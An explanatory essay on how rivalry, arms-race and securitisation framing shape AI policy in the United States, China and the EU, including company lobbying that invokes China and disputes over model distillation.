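# How rivalry and adversarial framing shape international AI governance and verification

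## What does it mean to frame AI governance as a contest between adversaries?

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements meant to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Officials in the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, often discuss it as part of a wider contest between the two countries. In 2017 the US National Security Strategy called China a "strategic competitor". He and Heeks's *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* describes how strategic competition then became the standard framing of China policy in both American parties. The Chinese government rejects talk of a new cold war and accuses Washington of a "cold war mentality" when the US restricts Chinese firms' access to technology.

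Rivalry framing means describing AI policy mainly as a contest against a named competitor or enemy, so that relative position matters most. For example, a safety test might delay every new American model by three months. Someone who cares about absolute outcomes would weigh the delay against the accidents the test prevents, while someone who thinks in terms of rivalry would want to know whether Chinese companies face the same delay. If they don't, the test looks to the second person like three months lost, even if it prevents accidents.

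He and Heeks argue that speakers who call the contest an "arms race" or a "cold war" cast the other state as a threat large enough to justify exceptional measures, and that "cold war" also brings in military imagery and a comparison with the Soviet Union. "Race" and "competition" need not imply any of that.

### How a frame works

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting certain parts of a situation and making them more salient, meaning easier for an audience to notice, understand or remember. He lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Journalists who used it presented a civil war abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their actions as atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the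 other side.

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that scores almost as well on tests as the best American ones. Two commentators can agree about the scores and still describe the release very differently.

| | As a threat to national security | As a reason for shared safety standards |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The American lead is shrinking | More companies, under more governments, can build models with dangerous capabilities |
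| Cause | The Chinese state, the firms it supports and the American chips that reached them | Know-how spreads, and no common rules bind the people who have it |
| Moral judgment | An authoritarian government must not lead in so powerful a technology | Every developer owes care to people outside its own country |
| Remedy | Tighter export controls, more public money, fewer rules for American firms | Joint testing, common reporting of accidents, an agreement that both sides can check |

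(Export controls are national rules that ban the sale of goods, such as AI chips, to certain destinations or require a license for it.) Both commentators could be right about everything they mention, but the national security version leaves out accidents with American models, and the shared-standards version leaves out what the Chinese military might do with the new model. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a frame includes, because readers can't weigh an alternative they never see.

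He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most subjects (72%) chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the certain option, only 22% chose it.

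That result comes from people answering a hypothetical question, and it may not apply to ministers, who have staff, intelligence reports and long-held opinions about China. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, since readers' existing beliefs affect what they notice. How often officials mention an adversary is therefore weak evidence about why they adopted a policy.

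Frames can also narrow the remedies that people feel able to propose. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news coverage offered two remedies: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait fell outside the frame, so it got little coverage and won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that when policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they turn a regulatory choice with several legitimate answers into a yes-or-no question about national survival.

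### Securitisation

Rivals need not be threats to each other's survival. Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as such a threat, one that justifies exceptional measures. The theory comes from Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where it began. Others in the 1990s wanted to widen the idea of security to cover poverty, human rights and the environment. Critical Legal Thinking's introductory essay *Key Concept* (2025) explains that Buzan and his colleagues kept the narrow meaning of security as survival and studied how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival.

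Their account has five parts:

- The securitising actor is whoever declares the threat. It is usually someone with authority, such as a minister or a military leader.
- The referent object is the thing that, according to the actor, must survive. Often it is the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or an animal species.
- The existential threat is the danger to that survival. Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, quotes the book's version of the claim: unless we tackle this problem, "everything else will be irrelevant".
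- The audience is the group that the actor has to convince, which may be the public or may be other politicians, officials or officers.
- Extraordinary measures are steps outside the normal rules, such as secrecy, special powers or the use of force.

One American proposal fits the scheme well. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission was the securitising actor, Congress the audience, the United States the referent object, a Chinese lead the threat, and the crash programme the extraordinary measure. The Copenhagen School calls a recommendation like this a securitising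 move, which becomes securitisation only if the audience accepts it.

The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances are acts. For example, a person who says "I do" at a wedding changes their legal status. Wæver held that labelling something a security issue makes it one. This is in slight tension with the requirement that an audience agree, and scholars have argued about how much the words achieve on their own. The audience requirement is more useful for AI policy because researchers can check for signs of agreement, such as whether a legislature approved funding or suspended a rule.

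Buzan and his colleagues sort issues into non-political ones, which governments leave alone; political ones, which they handle through ordinary debate and procedure; and securitised ones. Issues can move between these categories in either direction, and desecuritisation returns them to ordinary debate. Wæver generally prefers desecuritisation, and regards security as a failure to deal with a problem through normal politics. Some critics respond that governments ought to securitise dangers as grave as climate change, since they might then mobilise enough resources.

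### When the thing to protect is humanity

The referent object in the commission's proposal was one country. In macrosecuritisation, the referent object is humanity. Buzan and Wæver (2009) developed this idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* to correct their own school's overemphasis on states and groups of similar size. The school had focused on these groups because they easily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who appeals on behalf of all humanity has trouble finding an audience. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, later proposed a security policy whose core value is the survival of humankind and whose methods include mutual restraint.

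In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) class the statement as an example of macrosecuritisation in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) conclude in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that none of the many efforts to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. Sears blamed these failures on great-power rivalry, which leads states to put their own power and security ahead of humanity's survival. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post about a journal article on the atomic bomb, adds that when nuclear weapons first appeared, people disagreed about whether they were an existential threat. New technologies may face the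 same difficulty.

National and global securitisation can still favour the same measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the case of a government that forces its AI companies to guard their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, so that China cannot copy them. The government acts out of rivalry, but the safeguards also protect the weights from terrorists and criminals. In their opposite case, a state preemptively attacks a rival's data centres because it fears the rival is about to build a transformative system. Both governments are trying to protect a nation, so that aim is less useful for judging the effect on everyone else than the danger they have in mind and the measure they choose.

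### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also separate threat-based from risk-based securitisation, adapting a scheme by Rhinard and colleagues. Speakers who use threat language name an enemy and justify exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action. Those who use risk language describe conditions that could cause harm and justify precautions, such as safety margins. In ordinary politics, people treat AI as one good among several and bargain over the trade-offs between them.

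In the earlier example of the Chinese model, an official who talks of threat might call for a secret crash programme to stay ahead of Beijing. One who talks of risk might require extra testing of any equally capable model, whoever built it, because such models could help someone make a biological weapon. A third official might compare the cost of a subsidy for domestic AI firms with the cost of a new hospital.

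Risk-based securitisation broadens the 1998 theory, which included exceptional measures in its definition. Many of the measures proposed under it look like ordinary regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves say that a duty to report large training runs could pass through normal politics, as similar duties do in aviation and pharmaceuticals. They keep the category because some of the American texts they coded present AI as a special security problem without naming an enemy or demanding emergency powers. The word "risk" alone is not enough to identify such a text. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, finds that all three use the language of safety, risk and accountability while their regulatory systems remain fundamentally different.

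### Arms races, security dilemmas, compute and verification

An arms race is a rapid, competitive buildup of military capability by states responding to each other. The term fits warships or missiles more easily than AI, which is also used to draft letters and read X-rays. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to apply the term to AI competition as a whole, though they accept that military uses of AI could produce an arms race.

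A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another less secure and provoke a response. John Herz gave the classic statement of the idea in 1950. A government that sees its neighbour arming cannot tell whether the purpose is defence or attack, so it takes precautions, and the neighbour then faces the same uncertainty about those precautions. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted a conflict. AI is prone to this dilemma because a system that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in other people's.

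Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments focus on it because it is physical. Anyone with access to a model's files can copy them, and research ideas spread through papers and people, but training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much power as a town. Officials can count chips, and they know where to find the makers because very few firms can produce the most advanced ones. Nvidia designs a large share of these, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. He and Heeks note that digital technologies are harder to contain within borders than missiles are, though this is less true of compute than of any other part of AI.

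Verification means collecting and checking evidence that a party is keeping a commitment. If two governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would want more than the other's word and might ask for data centre records or inspections. The prover is the party that must show compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it.

### Three kinds of adversary

Writers on AI use adversarial language about states, about companies and about inspection, and the opposition has a different source in each case.

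States such as the United States and China compete for military power, wealth and influence. Each can seriously harm the other, and no higher authority can enforce an agreement between them.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, compete for customers, engineers and investment. Several of the leading ones are American and compete with each other under one government, which could in principle order them all to slow down together and leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. That option becomes hard to see when a company describes its commercial race as a national one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* documents how thoroughly large AI companies adopted the language of national security when the US government asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025.

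The prover and verifier are opposed because of their roles. A tax inspector can ask for receipts without disliking the taxpayer. Engineers who design an inspection system assume that the prover may cheat, because a check that works only on honest parties gives no evidence of honesty. Even two friendly states could sensibly build their agreement on that assumption. Hostility makes inspection harder, since whatever an inspector sees might help in a later attack. But designing a system to handle cheating does not imply that the other side will cheat or that an agreement is pointless.

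Calling a framing adversarial does not settle whether the threat is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that successful securitisation shows only that the portrayal of a threat was persuasive. A danger can also be real even if someone has an interest in announcing it. He and Heeks collect material on both sides. China's armed forces are pursuing "intelligentized warfare", while critics argue that American accounts exaggerate Chinese AI capabilities. The critics point to the Cold War, when American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Neither gap existed, although the Soviet Union did have bombers and missiles.

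## How do governments describe their rivals in AI policy?

American officials have presented AI as a contest with China since the late 2010s. In September 2026, President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese officials have treated AI as a field of international competition for just as long. But when they write for foreign readers, they focus mostly on every country's right to develop, American restrictions, and risks that all countries share.

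### The United States, 2017 to 2026

The 2017 National Security Strategy named China as a competitor, but it covered American security as a whole rather than AI in particular. Trump's first executive order on AI, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (February 2019), included a section on protecting the American advantage in the technology. In its *Final Report* of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, offered a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era". According to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021), the commissioners wanted the Pentagon to raise its yearly spending on AI research from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025, and non-defence spending to reach $32 billion by 2026.

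The Biden administration kept the language of competition in defence policy. The Defense Department's 2023 AI strategy, which He and Heeks quote, aimed for "decisive superiority on the battlefield". But Biden's main executive order on AI, from October 2023, dealt mostly with safety and regulation.

The call for a Manhattan Project came a year later from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). All 12 commissioners voted for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contains 32 recommendations. The first of the ten they considered most important was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher standard.

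The commissioners spelled out two steps:

- Congress would fund AI, cloud and data centre companies and let the executive branch sign contracts with them lasting several years.
- The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers'.

Both steps would speed up development, and neither concerns the safety of what the companies would build. This is partly because Congress created the USCC in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American national security, so its members study threats from China and have little reason to study accidents in American laboratories.

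ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that a year later, in 2025, the USCC's top recommendation was instead a new federal body for economic statecraft. The White House still drew the comparison with the atomic bomb that November, when Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission likened the programme's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to apply AI to scientific research, which is much narrower than a race to AGI.

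The Trump administration put the race into the title of its main AI policy document, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025). In the opening statement, Trump called it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, quoted by The Hill, his officials compare the AI race to the space race and say that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "economic and military benefits". The same sentence in the White House's online summary, *AI Action Plan*, says "economic and security benefits".

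Dominance is a purely relative goal, which the United States would miss if Chinese AI caught up, however good American AI became.

### Trump's statements of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Reporters asked Trump about this the next day in Ireland. *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but gave no details, and said "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't come about.

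In a social media post on 14 September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres, said that only China was happy about it, and told "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) reprints the post in full.

This is a clear case of rivalry framing, since Trump answered a question about safety by pointing to China's position in the race. It fits threat-based securitisation less well, because he barely criticised China. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* quotes him saying that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, "wants to get along" and that Beijing had been "very fair with us". Trump was about to host Xi in Washington. In his post, he casts Americans who object to AI as the enemies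 and China as the country that benefits from their objections.

The language did not rule out every safety measure either. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump signed a voluntary accord with leading AI executives on the safety of advanced models on 29 September, after dismissing AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier in the month.

The USCC's tone was harsher. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff research paper from March, described the two countries as "locked in a contest" that would shape the balance of power for decades. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, has a chapter titled "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize".

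### Threat language and risk language in American texts

These quotations come from the most quotable documents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure official and expert language more systematically. They collected 25 American "speech acts" (reports, orders, public statements and articles) from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", and counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together. Most of the codes came from securitisation theory, and the researchers added others after a first reading.

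"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575), "regulation" (457), "threat" (383) and "adversary" (255). "Regulation" occurred together with "risk" 66 times but with "adversary" only once, while "militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times. In these texts, people discussing regulation almost never referred to an adversary.

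The authors compared individual government documents by each code's share of all codings. The third document below comes from the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress.

| Code | Biden's executive order (2023) | NSCAI report | Congressional Research Service report (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 42.24% | not given | not given |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% | not given |
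| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% | 43.7% |
| Adversary | not given | 5.5% | 6.21% |

The researchers class Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as mainly risk-based. Biden wanted to prevent future harm through rules and didn't build the order around an enemy. They still count it as securitisation because it gives AI treatment that other risks don't get and names national security as one of the things at stake.

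One article classes the report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) as threat-based and counts 696 references to China in it. The article cites the commission's 2019 interim report, but that many references would fit the 2021 final report better, because it is more than 700 pages long.

Two texts contained no security language of either kind. One was a State Department text from September 2024, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke at an event on AI and sustainable development. Most of the technical and scientific organisations wrote about dangers to humanity as a whole. One of these was the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together Chinese and Western scientists. But in *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, casts the United States as the defender of the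 free world against rivals such as China. Project 2025, a policy agenda from conservative think tanks, describes the United States in a similar way.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer two explanations for why some government documents focus on threats and others on risks. One is that institutions write according to their mandates, so a national security commission focuses on threats and a regulator on risks. The other is that the focus changes with the administration, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They think they have too few texts to decide between the two explanations.

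Later events give some support to both explanations. The White House wrote mainly about risk in 2023 and about dominance in 2025, after a change of president. The USCC, however, used threat language under both presidents.

The study has serious limits. Its sample includes only government documents that already discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the counts can't show how common security language is in American AI policy overall. Long reports also add far more to the totals than one-sentence statements do. The Congressional Research Service report is titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, and a briefing on that subject will mention the military often, whatever its author thinks of China. The corpus covers only the United States and ends before nearly everything the current administration has written. The contrast between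 the executive order and the NSCAI report is large enough to take seriously, but it is based on only two documents.

### What Beijing says about development

The Chinese government, too, was thinking about its position relative to other countries from the start. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the country's basic text on AI, the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, in July 2017, a few months before the American strategy. In it, the council called AI a new focus of international competition, admitted that China was behind the developed countries, and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

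In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. China's historical anxiety about technological weakness and the Communist Party's long-standing concern for the security of its own rule make this easier.

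If Zeng is right, securitisation has a different audience in China than in Washington. The USCC had to persuade Congress to spend money. The Chinese leadership can already give the order, but it needs thousands of officials and managers to carry it out energetically.

Chinese texts for foreign readers are much less competitive. Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Its central claim about development is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan to win the AI race, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

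This message appeals to developing countries that have neither advanced chips nor leading AI companies. It also suits China, which would gain more than most from equal access to American chips.

### What Beijing says about containment

Chinese leaders often say that the United States is trying to hold their country back. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing and suppressing China. Until then he had tended not to name the United States in such complaints. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* opposes ideological dividing lines, exclusive groups, and the use of technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains. It doesn't name the United States, but Xi announced it the day after Washington tightened its export controls on AI chips.

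Chinese officials have often blamed a faction in the US rather than the whole country. Beijing complained, for example, that "some political forces in the US" were taking relations between the two countries hostage (quoted in He and Heeks). That wording leaves room for a deal with other Americans.

Beijing also has a low opinion of the USCC. An August article on the Shanghai news site Guancha, *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), describes the commission as hawkish. A USCC delegation had just made its first visit to China in seven years, and its leader had complained that he couldn't get many of the meetings he wanted. The article quotes Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, who says that Beijing regards the USCC as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, and sees risks and little benefit in letting the heads of technology companies speak frankly to the commissioners.

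The adversarial language that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) uses about China makes Chinese companies reluctant to talk to its commissioners. This leaves the commissioners with less first-hand information to correct their view of China. The USCC's rhetoric is probably only part of the cause, because the Chinese government restricts foreign access to its companies for its own reasons.

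### What Beijing says about shared risk

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* also calls for AI to stay under human control, for tests that match the level of risk, and for joint efforts to keep the technology from terrorists and organised criminals. In April 2025, Xi similarly told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he asked for early warning and emergency response systems. At the same meeting he called for self-reliance in AI, including in chips, so he evidently saw no conflict between guarding against accidents and competing.

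Chinese military writers describe AI much as their American counterparts do. He and Heeks quote Chinese military lawmakers and experts who call AI-enabled capabilities "a focal point in major power competition". Comparing an American defence report with a Chinese diplomatic initiative exaggerates the difference between the two countries. A fair comparison would pair Pentagon documents with those of the People's Liberation Army, and White House documents with those of the State Council.

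The United States and China probably still differ somewhat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The USCC, by contrast, proposed a Manhattan Project to race to something close to superintelligence.

The two governments have also endorsed the same text. According to Townhall, every member of the G20, including China and Russia, agreed in August 2026 to the Carolina Principles, which the Trump administration promoted. The principles advise governments to avoid creating new AI regulators and to write new rules only for novel harms that have already occurred. They are non-binding and require very little, so they are weak evidence that the two sides could agree on anything that required major concessions.

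### The European Union

European officials began with different aims. They wrote the EU's digital rules mainly to run a single market and protect citizens' rights, and the bloc has no army or intelligence service of its own. In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023), Daniel Mügge traces how security arguments entered this field. EU officials increasingly defend technology rules as a way for Europe to maintain its position between larger powers, and not only as protection for consumers.

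Since 2019 the European Commission has deliberately described China as a partner, an economic competitor and a systemic rival, depending on the subject. In October 2023 it listed AI among the four technologies it considered most sensitive for economic security. But the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, excludes military and national security uses, which remain the responsibility of member states.

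### The comparison with Japan

Kerry McInerney argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), an article in *Big Data & Society*, that American talk of an AI arms race with China draws on old racial stereotypes about Asia and technology. She says it repeats the American fear of Japanese industry in the 1980s.

AI was part of that earlier scare. In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers for artificial intelligence. American officials feared losing the lead, and the Pentagon's research agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The Japanese project fell well short of its aims, and Japan's economy stagnated in the 1990s.

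The Japanese precedent shows that American officials can badly overestimate a foreign technology programme, but it is a weaker guide to China's intentions. Japan was an ally that hosted American troops, and American planners did not expect to fight it. China's armed forces rehearse military operations around Taiwan, and the USCC reported in 2024 that China had tested an intercontinental missile over the South Pacific for the first time in more than 40 years.

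American officials maintain that they are describing real military and intelligence threats. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission concludes in its latest annual report that the People's Liberation Army is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI. The commissioners also found that Chinese chipmakers still lag well behind, which suggests they are not exaggerating every Chinese capability.

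The fullest recent statement of American officials' case against Chinese AI is a joint report of 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The chairmen cite two Chinese companies as precedents, the drone maker DJI and the telecoms company Huawei. A House committee called Huawei's equipment a threat in 2012, and Congress later paid to remove it under a $5 billion programme. In both cases, the chairmen write, "the warning came early" and the response came far too late. They think AI will be harder to deal with because a model can spread through other products under new names.

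Much of the evidence in the chairmen's foreword concerns low prices, state subsidies, copying and the danger of depending on a foreign supplier. Americans made nearly the same complaints about Japanese chips and cars, so McInerney's comparison is partly justified here, although the complaints may be accurate this time.

The rest of the chairmen's argument has no counterpart in the Japanese case. They cite an American AI developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer that reported the finding competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the chairmen also cite the US government's standards institute, which called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable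 open-weight model so far.

He and Heeks report critics' charge that American accounts exaggerate Chinese AI capabilities. If the Zhipu results are right, that charge no longer holds for cyberattacks. But a capable model that anyone can download is dangerous in the hands of criminals anywhere, even those with no connection to Beijing, and the chairmen's own example is of that kind. They describe attacks on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The chairmen present the attacks as a warning about China, but an official who preferred the language of risk could cite them to argue for safety tests on every powerful open-weight model, including American ones.

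## How do AI and chip companies use and feed the rivalry?

The largest American AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete mainly with each other. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) concludes that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

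But when these companies want something from Washington, they often name China as the competitor. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* presents his request alongside remarks by senators from both parties that America had to beat China. If a rule slowed every American developer equally, OpenAI would lose its position only if a company not bound by it were catching up.

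### One rival, several remedies

Anthropic sells access to models whose files it keeps secret, and it needs chips but doesn't sell them. Its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, calls it "essential that the US and its allies stay ahead" of authoritarian governments. The company asks Washington to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, and punish firms that copy American models. It says these measures might let the US lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

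Anthropic says it wants this lead because powerful AI could let a dictatorship repress people without human enforcers, and because a new capability could reach the Chinese military within weeks. It also argues that safety would suffer if American and Chinese developers were nearly level, since companies would feel pressure to skip precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. Dario Amodei had already defended export controls in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that the release made the controls "even more existentially important".

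Nvidia wants to sell its chips abroad. American licensing rules for the H20, a chip it offered in China, led to a multibillion-dollar inventory charge, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Nvidia calling new export restrictions "misguided" in January 2025 and arguing that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Lisa Su, chief executive of the rival chip designer AMD, made a similar case at the hearing where Altman spoke, warning that countries unable to adopt American technology would turn to someone else's.

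David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, took the chipmakers' side. He defined winning as "the world runs on the American technology stack", from chips and data centres to models. He thought it better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the US export controls, and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind.

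Meta has released many of its models for anyone to download. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that closing American models to keep them from China wouldn't work and would only put the US and its allies at a disadvantage. In August 2026, in a text that Rendall and colleagues quote, he stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Anthropic counts open release among the dangers of Chinese models because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, an objection that also applies to Meta's open models.

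Each company recommends policies that suit its business, but beliefs about AGI also explain some of the disagreement. People who expect AGI within a few years, and think the first country to build it will gain lasting dominance, see chip sales to China as reckless. Those who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, care more about whose products the world buys. Transformer reports that fear of China reaching AGI first drove much of the Biden administration's policy, while Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

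### What companies gain from the race story

In *When the chips are down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim study technology companies and their backers as "power brokers" in the US-China race. Their approach is historical: they trace who invoked China and which policies those people were promoting. The Transformer article, which one of the four wrote from the paper, includes these cases:

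- In 2017, Altman told people in American intelligence that OpenAI would need billions from the government to match an "AGI Manhattan Project" already under way in China. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".
- In 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.
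- In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models. Visitors read that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.
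- Later in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan. It used China to support every proposal, including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data.

The article also describes two networks of influence. Under Biden, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the think tanks CSET and RAND appear to have encouraged the strategy of restricting chips. Under Trump, people with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel took senior posts, and officials began to cite the same race as a reason to deregulate and export. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded both think tanks.

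This evidence clearly shows that companies used the argument and what they stood to gain. It shows less clearly that they influenced officials. Officials had their own military reasons to restrict chip sales, and they did so against Nvidia's wishes. An official who already believed in the race may also have hired people who agreed with him.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, is more concerned with how the story of an AI race helps companies than with who spread it. It calls the race a "critical asset" for American AI firms. Governments that see AI as a contest give the firms money and support. The firms can then describe demands for accountability as harmful to the nation, and they become too strategically important to fail. The institute says that industry lobbyists cited the race to oppose a federal data protection law, a 2022 package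 of antitrust bills and a bill on AI accountability. The data protection law and the antitrust bills had little to do with weapons or AGI, so the argument's appeal to lobbyists can't have depended on either.

Chip companies have gained less. The AI Now Institute calls the race a "double-edged sword" for them, because fear of China brings them subsidies but also closes off the huge Chinese market. Nvidia has responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should be able to produce its own AI. These national projects give Nvidia new customers, and a country that builds its AI on Nvidia's chips still depends on an American supplier.

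### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their outputs to build competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had used its outputs this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses and other technical records.

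By May, Anthropic was calling the practice "systematic industrial espionage". It cited an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation as a "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on. It also cited a former researcher at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who said companies used distillation to avoid building their own supplies of training data.

DeepSeek's researchers gave a partial reply in 2025, when *Nature* published their paper on the R1 model. They said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its underlying model might have contained some AI-written text. That reply doesn't cover the later accusations about Claude.

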